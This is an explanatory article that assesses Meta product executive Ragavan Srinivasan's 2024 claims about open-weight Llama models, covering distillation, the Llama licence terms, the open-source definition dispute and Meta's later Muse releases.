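# Ragavan Srinivasan on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 releases

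## Srinivasan's role at Meta and his 2024 interviews

Ragavan Srinivasan was the Meta vice president of product responsible for Llama, its family of large language models, when the company released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text and then writes its own text in response to requests. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, let anyone download its Llama models for free, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their strongest models on their own machines and charged for access. Srinivasan's public remarks on the 2024 releases come from two launch-day news stories and one long podcast interview.

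Srinivasan had worked with open software for much of his career. After open-source roles at Hewlett-Packard and VMware, he was a director of product at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, from June 2009 to August 2012. He then spent nine years at Facebook, where he became head of product for Facebook AI. He left at the end of 2021 for General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, and returned to Meta in November 2023.

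Those dates come from The Org's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, an entry in a directory of company organisation charts. His time at Mozilla has other support. Mozilla still hosts his posts about its app marketplace and about Firefox Home, an iPhone app, and one of Mozilla's founders credited him with the marketplace announcement (Eich (2012), in *Mobile Web API Evolution*). An investor database entry, Zonebourse's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, gives the same years for Mozilla, Facebook and General Catalyst, but it may draw on the same profile as The Org, and it omits his return to Meta. So only The Org's entry supports the month of his return. He was certainly back by 18 April 2024, when Fortune's AI reporter quoted him as the executive in charge of Llama (Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*).

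### Weights, APIs and training

A Llama download is mainly a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The model learns them in training, and they determine what it writes in response to any input. In *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI*, his 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Srinivasan described them as "basically how the model makes decisions". A model's size is its number of weights, so an "8B" model has eight billion. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, an 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. A 405B model takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs data-centre hardware.

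An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, whatever the licence allows them to do afterwards. Anyone who has the weights can change the model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they ask it. The developer also cannot take back the weights once they have been downloaded. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives others access only through an app or an API, which lets a program send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. This allows the developer to watch how people use the model, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. Srinivasan and his colleagues usually called Llama "open source", an older term for software that anyone may use, study, change and share. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, rejects that use of the term.

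Pre-training is the first and by far the most expensive stage of training. The model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Llama's training text contained more than 15 trillion tokens, and Meta used over 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train the 405B model, according to VentureBeat. Srinivasan told the podcast that pre-training is the stage at which "you pack a lot of knowledge in", and that very few organisations can afford it.

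Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. His example was a company doing drug discovery. A general model's training covers protein sequences to some extent but not the company's own research data, so the company can adjust the weights by training the model on that data. This is one reason a business might want the weights themselves. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer has to send them its data and never receives the resulting weights.

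### The releases he missed and the releases he worked on

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 only to researchers who applied. It had reason to be careful. Three months earlier, it had taken down a web demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, after three days because the model invented research papers and wrote offensive nonsense. Within weeks of Llama's release, someone leaked the full model, and it spread through online forums while Meta sent takedown requests. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain about the risk of misuse.

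Developers liked the leaked model and asked Meta to open the next one. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes the debate that followed, based on interviews with several participants. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, its head of fundamental AI research, wanted a wide release. Other executives asked how Meta would make money from a free product, and what the legal consequences would be if someone used it for a hacking spree. The leaders debated the release in weekly calls until Zuckerberg decided, and on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

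Srinivasan was at General Catalyst throughout these events. When Bilawal Sidhu, the host of The TED AI Show, asked how much debate the leak had set off inside Meta, he began by saying "I wasn't here when some of these decisions happened" and then relayed what he had since heard from people who were. He said Meta shared a model with researchers, found to its surprise that developers wanted it too, and opened Llama 2 in response. Goldman's interviews support his account of the surprise and the demand. They also cover the takedown requests, the senators and the executives who argued against release, all of which he left out. Because he described a philosophy instead of the debate he was asked about, her article is a much better source for these events.

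By the time of the next release he was in charge of the product. Meta brought out three sets of models between April and September 2024:

| Release | Date | Sizes | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8B and 70B | Seven times as much training data as Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 405B, with updated 8B and 70B models | Eight languages; inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, roughly a 400-page novel |
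| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1B and 3B (text only); 11B and 90B (text and images) | Image reading; models small enough for some phones |

The July date comes from *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg* (Cheung, 2024), a newsletter interview conducted that day. Meta released the September models at Connect, its annual developer conference, and presented them there as a significant upgrade (Meta, 2024). VentureBeat reported all four sizes.

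On 18 April, the largest Llama 3 model, with more than 400 billion parameters, was still in training. Meta told Fortune that after safety testing in the coming months it would decide whether and how to release the model. Fortune had first reported that Meta had already decided to release it, and corrected the story the same day without explaining the source of the error. In the same story, Srinivasan said the model was "trending to be on par" with some of the leading closed models of the day. He was predicting how an unfinished model would perform and did not promise that anyone outside Meta would get the weights, though readers who know what happened in July can easily read such a promise into his words.

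### The three interviews

The Fortune story of 18 April quotes just over twenty words from Srinivasan, all about how capable the largest model would be. Goldman called him "Meta's VP of product in charge of Llama".

VentureBeat spoke to Srinivasan for its report on the launch of Llama 3.1 on 23 July and quoted about a hundred words from him on the performance of the 405B model and its use as a "teacher" for smaller ones. It gave his title as "vice president of AI Program Management", which is probably a mistake. A program manager coordinates the work and its schedule, while a product manager decides what to build and for whom. Fortune, The TED AI Show and The Org all place him in product, and he told The TED AI Show that he was responsible for Llama's roadmap.

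The TED AI Show episode is the only one of the three interviews in which he had time to argue his case. It came out on 15 October, runs for 50 minutes including advertisements, and introduces Srinivasan as Meta's vice president of product. Sidhu probably recorded it within days of the Llama 3.2 launch, since Srinivasan described what developers were doing with the small models as "just the first two days". They began with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, which Srinivasan used for joking with friends on WhatsApp and for helping his children with calculus he had forgotten. They then discussed Meta's reasons for building its own models and giving them away, business uses, the meaning of "open source", the cost of training, competitors, regulation, safeguards against misuse, and why anyone should trust Meta with AI. Sidhu asked several hard questions but rarely pressed for a second answer. After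 Srinivasan's answer about trust, Sidhu asked about his hopes for future models, and he closed the episode by calling Meta's openness "refreshing".

The podcast app Metacast used AI to generate its full transcript of the interview and warns that it may be inaccurate. Many of the errors are harmless, such as "Rogovan Sreenivasan" for the guest's name and "creative comments" for Creative Commons. Others change the meaning. Sidhu's reference to 405-billion-parameter models becomes "four or five billion", and in the answer on regulation "Llama" becomes "LLM" (large language model), so a remark about Meta's own product reads like one about the whole technology.

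The Metacast text also has no speaker labels. A figure of 24,000 H100 chips for training Llama 3 comes right after Srinivasan's vaguer "tens of thousands", and only the phrase "the stat that I have in front of me" suggests that the host was reading it out. The transcript is good enough for following the general argument, but any point that depends on a single word or number needs to be checked against the recording or TED's own transcript, to which the show directs its listeners.

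### Whose views he was giving

Srinivasan spoke as an officer of the company, close to a launch each time. Other people at Meta were making much the same case. On the day of the 405B release, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, compared the new model with its closed rivals for Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. Two days later, another product manager, Joe Spisak, discussed Llama and open source in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, which introduced him as leading the team behind Llama. Hays (2024) reported in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’* that Manohar Paluri, an engineering vice president, told a Fortune conference in December that a world with "an API for intelligence" was a ridiculous idea.

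Srinivasan was also not the main public face of the product. He was not among the five speakers in Meta's *Developer Keynote* (2024) at Connect in September. Chaya Nayak, a director of product management, presented *Llama 101* (2024), Meta's introductory Llama session at the same conference.

Srinivasan says "we" in most of his podcast answers. Those answers are best taken as statements of Meta's position by someone well placed to know it, and readers can't infer from them what he argued for in meetings. Zuckerberg made the most important decision, to open Llama 2, and Srinivasan had no part in it.

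A few passages seem more personal. Srinivasan compared Llama with the open-source browsers that displaced closed ones, a natural comparison for someone who spent three years at Mozilla. His tone in the dispute over the term "open source" also differed from that of Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who likened the critics to people who think vinyl is the only real way to hear music. Srinivasan granted that the community still had to work out what the term means for a model, and cited Creative Commons as a case where people had solved a similar problem. He also answered a question about safety at some length in October, whereas Paluri, asked about it in December, talked about the benefits of openness instead.

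These differences are in manner, though, and he never disagreed with the company on substance. His career makes it plausible that he believed what he said about openness. But he was also paid to say it, and three interviews given around product launches cannot show how much of it he would have said anyway.

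## Why he said Meta should release the weights

Srinivasan told The TED AI Show that releasing Llama's weights gives developers more control over the model and the data they put into it, and lets Meta benefit from the improvements that outsiders make. He also predicted that open technology would eventually win, as he thought it had on the web. He gave these reasons in answer to different questions, and some are much better than others.

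### Control over data and models

Srinivasan said most of Meta's users are on phones. Phones lose their connection, and they hold data that people don't want to send to any provider's servers, even if the provider promises privacy. A small enough model can run on the phone. Developers were already running the 3B model inside a web browser. One had connected Llama to the iMessages on a laptop and was asking it questions about old texts, which would also work on a plane without a connection.

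This is probably his best argument. An outside developer who wants to pick a model, change it and ship it inside an app needs the weights. A company can put a model on a phone without publishing the weights, as Google was already doing with Gemini Nano on some Android phones. But Google decides which phones get that model and what apps may do with it.

He made a similar case for businesses. Source code is often among a company's most valuable property, and a firm in a regulated industry may want to keep it on its own machines, which rules out an outside API. This applies to some firms, but Srinivasan also said that many developers typically use Llama through cloud providers, so they send their data to someone else's computers, much as OpenAI's customers do. They do gain a choice of host, since several companies offer the same model and a customer can move between them.

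Two of his other examples don't require the weights. One was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a company's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt so the model can answer from them. Srinivasan described the result as a chatbot "trained on just your enterprise's knowledge", but the method involves no training and works with a closed model behind an API. The other was sending easy prompts, such as a question about the weather, to a small model and hard ones to a large model. OpenAI's customers could already do that with GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini.

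Srinivasan said the drug company in his example needs access to the model's weights because it has to adjust them in fine-tuning. It does have to adjust them, but it can do so without having access to them. On 20 August 2024, two months before the episode came out, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, then its main model, to all paying developers without releasing the weights.

So the drug company could get a customised model from a closed provider if it was willing to upload its data, but it could not choose the training method or keep using the model after OpenAI retired it. Srinivasan's colleague Joe Spisak was more accurate on this point, telling Sequoia Capital that plenty of APIs allow this kind of work, "but ultimately you want control".

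### What Meta gains

Sidhu asked why Meta built its own models when Apple was relying heavily on OpenAI and Google. Srinivasan answered that a company with so many users has to decide for itself which languages a model learns, whether it can speak, and which abilities come first. That is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't explain why Meta released the weights, since OpenAI and Google had just as much control over their own models.

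He came closer to an explanation when Sidhu asked how Meta measured its return on an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. He said outsiders had worked out how to run Llama efficiently on many kinds of chip, which matters to a company that runs it for a vast number of people. They had also written software to connect it to other systems, including obscure databases, and Meta could use that software instead of writing its own. "So this isn't only altruistic," he said. His explanation is plausible, and other companies have benefited from open software in the same way. But he put no figure on the savings and didn't say how Meta measured them.

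Srinivasan also cited the falling price of using AI models as a sign of Llama's impact, saying that rivals had to compete with a good model that anyone could host. Lower prices also suited Meta, which made its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs from selling access to models. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), an explainer from the news agency AFP, reported the suspicion that Meta had come late to AI and was using a free model to open up the field.

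The explainer was about "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", the open letter Zuckerberg published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He offered developers much the same benefits as Srinivasan did three months later, but was franker about Meta's interests. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. He added that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would a closed provider's, because Meta did not sell access to models. Srinivasan only touched on this, saying that most large models were available only through APIs because the companies driving the field had cloud businesses.

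### Downloads, users and Metamate

Outside improvements depend on outside users, but Srinivasan didn't say in any of his three interviews how many Llama had. On the podcast he described what a few unnamed developers had built. Meta published running totals of Llama downloads: 300 million in July 2024, almost 350 million in August, over 600 million in November and 1 billion in March 2025. It also named companies that used Llama, including Goldman Sachs and AT&T.

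These numbers show that interest was large and growing, but they don't measure how many people used the models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counts requests for a model's files. One developer who tries four sizes of Llama adds at least four to the count, and an automated system that downloads a new copy whenever it restarts can add hundreds. The count can also understate the number of users, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and a company can share copies internally.

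The pace of growth is another reason for caution. Meta's download total rose by about 50 million between the July and August announcements, then by about 250 million more by November. The increase may have come from more people using Llama, especially after the small 3.2 models came out in September, or from more automated downloads. The named customers are better evidence that businesses used Llama for real work, though each may have used it for anything from one pilot project to most of its AI.

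Srinivasan offered Metamate, Meta's internal assistant, as an example of what a company could do with Llama. He said it ran "on top of" Llama and that nearly all employees used it daily, for tasks like writing code and looking up holiday rules. In December 2024 Fortune reported that Metamate also used OpenAI's GPT-4. The report doesn't contradict what he said, but it weakens his example, because Meta knew Llama better than anyone and still added a competitor's closed model.

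### The browser comparison

Srinivasan's broadest argument was that, historically, a technology starts with one or two closed systems, then an open alternative appears, and over time most people adopt it. His example was the web, where "everyone started using the open source browsers".

This is partly true. Firefox took a large share of the market from Microsoft's Internet Explorer in the 2000s, and Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. But by 2024 most people were using Google's Chrome, which combines Chromium with closed Google code, and Google's employees write most of Chromium. Open code became dominant, but Google has more influence over it than anyone else, which differs from Srinivasan's description of an ecosystem "by the community for the community".

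Cost further weakens the comparison. Programmers who dislike the direction of an open-source browser can copy the code and keep developing it without its owner. Developers can keep fine-tuning an old Llama model, but pre-training the next one is far too expensive for them, as Srinivasan stressed. They need a company to keep paying for new models and releasing the weights.

Linux, the open-source operating system that Zuckerberg cited as his precedent in the July letter, fits the argument better. Many companies pay for its development, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be several organisations that each pre-train and release strong models, but Srinivasan stressed that only one organisation was doing this.

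### "The only organization"

Srinivasan told Sidhu that Meta is "the only organization that pre-trains and open sources". The quote comes from a machine-generated transcript, but the wording is probably about right because Sidhu agreed with the point in his next question.

Taken literally, the claim was false. By October 2024, Mistral in France, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Google, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States had each pre-trained and released models that anyone could download. When Sidhu brought up Google's Gemma models a few minutes later, Srinivasan replied that some companies make only a "token" open offering. He was criticizing their level of commitment, but he conceded that the models exist.

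Later, in his answer about regulation, he said that nobody else was releasing models "at our scale". This claim is more defensible, and a rough calculation can test it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the weights should change. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count. The table applies this rule to the model sizes and amounts of training text that the developers published.

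| Model | Released | Weights active per token | Training tokens | Computation, as a share of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | about 1/2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | about 1/5 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | June 2024 | 27 billion | 13 trillion | about 1/17 |
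| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8 trillion | about 1/36 |
| OLMo 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | February 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | about 1/350 |

Mistral's largest model at the time, Mistral Large 2, had 123 billion weights, but the company did not publish the amount of training text.

Meta was ahead of all of them, so the qualified claim holds. But it led Nvidia by only about a factor of two, and Alibaba had trained on more text. The Allen Institute, which had by far the smallest model, was the most open of the group because it also published its training data.

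Meta's lead did not last. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who blogs about model releases, wrote that Llama had "very real competition" from Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen (Willison 2026). By October 2026 Meta claimed only to have the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

### Whether Llama stayed open

Srinivasan also promised that Llama "is going to stay open" and called this part of Meta's long-term strategy. People who spend their nights and weekends building tools for a model want to know that it will remain available. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been more guarded in April 2024, when he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he was strongly in favour of open source but did not commit to releasing everything Meta made.

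Meta kept the promise for one more generation, releasing the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. It also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in a post about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

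The next major model arrived in April 2026 under a new name, Muse Spark, from a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not release its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot away from the company's open-source strategy. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was even more restricted than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because only selected partners could reach it through an API. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and in October it did so with one of them:

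| Date | Model | How outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Downloadable weights |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's apps; API for selected partners |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | API |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | API; weights from 15 October |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Downloadable weights |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | API and Meta's apps |
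| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | API |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | API |

Apart from some research models, Meta released no open-weight successor to Llama 4 for sixteen months, until Muse Glimmer, a 30B model. Willison ran a compressed copy of about 18 gigabytes on his own computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants where privacy matters, almost exactly the use Srinivasan had described for small Llama models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed Meta's return to open weights to demand, because the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control of their models.

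Muse Spark 1.2 followed in October under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they are the same model. It has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. In 2024 Srinivasan described the 405B model as one to use through cloud APIs. Two years later, someone with enough money could run a larger model at home, which strengthens his argument about control.

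But Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after first offering it, when it already had better models. It had been selling Muse Spark 1.3 since September, and three days before opening 1.2 it had released Muse Wonder. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) described Muse Wonder as the company's most capable model yet for agent work. Meta kept that model proprietary, and Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, cited security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

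Srinivasan's promise was about Llama, and Meta kept it by releasing Llama 4 with open weights. But he had also said more broadly that a company can "either fully commit to open source or not", and that developers see through those that try to do a little of each. Meta now sells its best models and releases the weights of others. An 816-billion-weight model is much more than a token offering, but this approach is closer to Google's in 2024 than to the one Srinivasan was defending.

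Meta's incentives had also changed. Zuckerberg had said that Meta did not sell access to models, but that stopped being true when Meta opened a paid API. The API's prices also illustrate Srinivasan's warning about private data. Willison noted that Muse Spark 1.2 cost $1.25 per million input tokens, or 10 cents for customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products.

On the day Muse Glimmer came out, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay warning against leaving advanced AI under the control of a few companies, institutions or governments. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open-source AI is important but said it needs support "beyond these corporate interests" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026)). The sixteen-month gap is a good argument for Lane's view, because developers who had built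 on Llama kept the models they had but had to go to Meta's competitors for a newer open one.

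## The 405B model: comparison with closed models, distillation and licence

Srinivasan told Goldman in April that the unfinished 405B model would match "some of the best-in-class proprietary models". When it was released in July, he told VentureBeat it would be "incredibly competitive" with many of them.

### How the 405B model scored

Meta published its test results in a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on the day of the release. The table shows five of these results as percentages. The GPT-4 column is for the January 2024 version. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in May and June, after Srinivasan made his forecast.

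| Test | What it measures | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

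Srinivasan's April forecast was right about the closed models on the market that month. The 405B model beat the January version of GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 scores in the paper's main comparison. The comparison leaves out Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model in April, but Anthropic had reported scores for it of 50.4 on GPQA, 60.1 on MATH and 84.9 on HumanEval, all lower than the 405B model's.

He also told Goldman that the model would have additional capabilities "baked into it". Meta hoped at the time that its most capable Llama 3 models would handle images and video. The 405B model released in July handles only text, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also read images, so the parity he forecast was limited to text.

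"Incredibly competitive" is too vague to be right or wrong, but the scores support it fairly well. The 405B model beat GPT-4o on nine of the 16 scores and trailed on seven. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it led on eight, trailed on six and tied on one. Claude's eight-point lead in graduate-level science is a real difference, but many of the others are too small to matter. GPT-4o's lead on HumanEval, for example, comes to about two of the 164 problems.

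According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company ran these tests itself and chose which to feature after trying the model on more than 150 datasets. Its researchers wrote in the paper that the model was "close to matching the state-of-the-art", a better description than Srinivasan's. Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, also placed it in the same class as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though he was commenting on launch-day benchmarks.

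Srinivasan's other claim in July, that the 405B model was the best open model, is easier to accept. The model beat Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, the open-weight model closest to it in size, on all ten tests for which the paper has scores for both.

All of these models are long out of date. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best publicly available closed models. The leading closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released.

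### The "teacher model"

Few developers could afford to run the 405B model for every request, and Srinivasan didn't expect them to. He described it to VentureBeat as a "teacher model". "Maybe it's not directly deployed," he said, but a developer could distil its knowledge into a smaller model for a particular job. Distillation means training a small "student" model on a larger one's output.

Developers distil the 405B model into a smaller one because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Even in a version that Meta prepared with each weight rounded from 16 bits to 8, the 405B model needs about 405 gigabytes of memory, which requires a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. An 8B student at 16 bits needs about 16 gigabytes, so it fits on a single chip, and it does roughly a fiftieth of the arithmetic for each token.

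Suppose a home insurer wants a cheap model to sort claim letters by the cause of the damage. It could proceed like this:

1. The insurer collects 20,000 old letters and removes the personal details.
2. It rents a server for the 405B model and asks it for the cause of the damage in each letter.
3. Staff check the answers and throw out the bad ones.
4. Engineers fine-tune the 8B model on the letters and the remaining answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely.
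5. They test the student on letters that they kept out of its training. If it does well enough, the insurer stops paying for the teacher.

The student becomes good at this job without gaining the teacher's general knowledge. It also learns any mistakes that the teacher makes regularly and the staff miss.

Engineers can get more out of each letter by using the teacher's probabilities. A language model doesn't directly choose a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. For a pipe that burst during a storm, the teacher might give "plumbing" 70%, "storm" 25% and "other" 5%. The written answer is just "plumbing", so a student trained on the text never learns that "storm" was a reasonable second choice. To pass that on, engineers train the student to reduce this quantity, added up over all the tokens in the vocabulary:

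loss = sum of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The loss is zero when p and q are equal for every token. A student that gave "plumbing" 70%, "storm" 5% and "other" 25% would have a loss of about 0.32, using natural logarithms. If the engineers trained only on the word "plumbing", that student would get the same score as one that matched the teacher. The comparison is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, as the Llama 3.1 models do.

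Meta also used the 405B model as a teacher to improve the 8B and 70B models in post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Test results on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model's download page, are consistent with this. Before post-training, the new 8B model scored 66.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same as its Llama 3 predecessor. After post-training, it scored 51.9 on MATH, compared with 29.1 for its predecessor, and 72.6 on HumanEval, compared with 60.4. It scored lower than its predecessor on GPQA, with 30.4 compared with 34.6. Meta also changed other parts of post-training, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher.

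### Whether distillation needs the teacher's weights

Srinivasan told The TED AI Show that making a specialised model takes access to the "internal guts" of the larger one, which developers don't typically get without its weights. This is wrong for the most common kind of distillation, which needs only the larger model's written answers, and any API can supply those.

In a well-known early example of distillation, Stanford researchers in March 2023 trained the smallest version of the first Llama, an open-weight model, on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's closed models. They called the result Alpaca. On 1 October 2024, two weeks before the interview with Srinivasan came out, OpenAI added distillation to its API, which let developers save answers from its large models and use them to fine-tune the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Srinivasan probably recorded the interview a few days before that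 announcement, but developers had been able to do this with their own tools for more than a year.

He was closer to the truth about matching probabilities. A developer who runs the 405B model can read the probability of each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary at every step, while OpenAI's API returned probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens. OpenAI chose that limit, though, and a provider could supply all the probabilities while keeping its weights private.

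Open weights matter more for the student than for the teacher, because the insurer can run an 8B Llama anywhere, while a distilled GPT-4o mini stays on OpenAI's servers. The bigger obstacle with the teacher was usually legal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all prohibited customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Developers who wanted to build one needed a strong teacher whose owner allowed it, and Meta didn't until July 2024.

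### What the licence allowed

Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 under two versions of its own contract, the Llama Community License. Anyone could use, change and share the models for free, including in commercial products, subject to conditions. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, marked every change between the versions. These are the ones that matter most for distillation:

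| | Llama 3, April 2024 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Using Llama's outputs to improve other language models | Forbidden, except for Llama 3 and models derived from it | Allowed |
| Naming a model made with Llama, if its developer releases it | Name must start with "Llama 3" | Name must start with "Llama", even if the developer used only Llama's outputs |
| Credit on products | "Built with Meta Llama 3" if the product uses Llama | "Built with Llama" if the product contains Llama |

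Developers could already use one Llama 3 model to teach another under an exception in the April version of the licence. Srinivasan's example to VentureBeat, in which the 405B model teaches the 8B or 70B, would probably have been allowed under the old wording. The July change mainly helped people who wanted to train models other than Llama.

The naming rule limited how much it helped them. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who trains a new model partly on text generated by the 405B and has to call it "Llama Xxxx". A start-up might not mind, but a company like Mistral is unlikely to start its model's name with a competitor's brand. The rule covers only models that a developer distributes or makes available, so the insurer could call an internal claims sorter whatever it liked.

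Under both versions, a business whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users also had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. The count is for the calendar month before each release, so on a plain reading a company that passed 700 million after a release would keep its rights to that version. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in the Llama 2 licence as a move to lock out rivals and contrasted it with Meta's altruistic tone. The clause remained in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, the newest version when Srinivasan gave his podcast interview.

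The licence also includes an acceptable use policy, which prohibits crime, fraud, disinformation and malicious code, as many companies' terms do. But it rules out some lawful work too, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid. Researchers and government agencies can ask for an exception for a prohibited use. It is unclear how Meta could enforce the policy when Llama runs on someone else's computer.

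If a licensee breaches the agreement, Meta can end it, and the licensee must then stop using the model and delete it. A licensee that sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes its copyright or patents, loses its licence automatically. Users of ordinary open-source software don't usually risk losing their licence by suing over copyright.

### Whether Llama is open source

On The TED AI Show, Sidhu observed that Meta seemed to be offering open weights. Srinivasan replied that people had defined open source with software in mind, whereas a model combines software, data and "a bunch of weights". He compared this with writing and other creative work. Open-source licences didn't quite fit such content, so people came up with Creative Commons, a set of licences that set out how others may use and credit a work. He expected the community to agree on something similar for models. Until then, he presented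 the downloadable weights and Llama Stack, a set of standard interfaces for building on Llama, as Meta's version of openness.

The community was further along than he made it sound. The Open Source Initiative (2024) released its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October, 13 days after the episode, at the end of a two-year process. The definition applies the freedoms of open-source software to AI systems, including the freedom to use them for any purpose without asking permission. The developer also has to provide three things, which the Open Source Initiative sets out in detail:

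- the weights, on terms that the Initiative approves
- the complete code for training and running the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

Meta rejected the definition immediately. A spokesperson said there is "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't cover the complexities of modern models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Srinivasan made almost the same argument.

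The argument about data is reasonable. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, but a model has no exact equivalent. Developers can change a model a great deal by fine-tuning its weights without the original data, but they need that data to check what went into the model or to rebuild it. The Initiative had to compromise, so it asks for a full description of the data, including its origin, but accepts that a developer may be unable to share some of it. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, Srinivasan's former employer, supported the compromise and warned that an "ideologically pristine" standard that no developer could meet might backfire.

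Llama falls short of even the compromise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta removed duplicates and gives the final mix as about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but it doesn't list the sources. Meta said it withheld the data for safety, but SiliconANGLE suspected that copyright lawsuits were a bigger reason.

Srinivasan's argument is a much weaker defence of the licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argued that nobody needs the new AI definition to judge Llama, because its licence already fails the old one for software. Under that older definition, a licence can't discriminate against particular users, as Meta's user limit does, or against fields of work, as its use policy does. Neither restriction has anything to do with how models differ from software, and Meta could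 remove both without publishing any training data.

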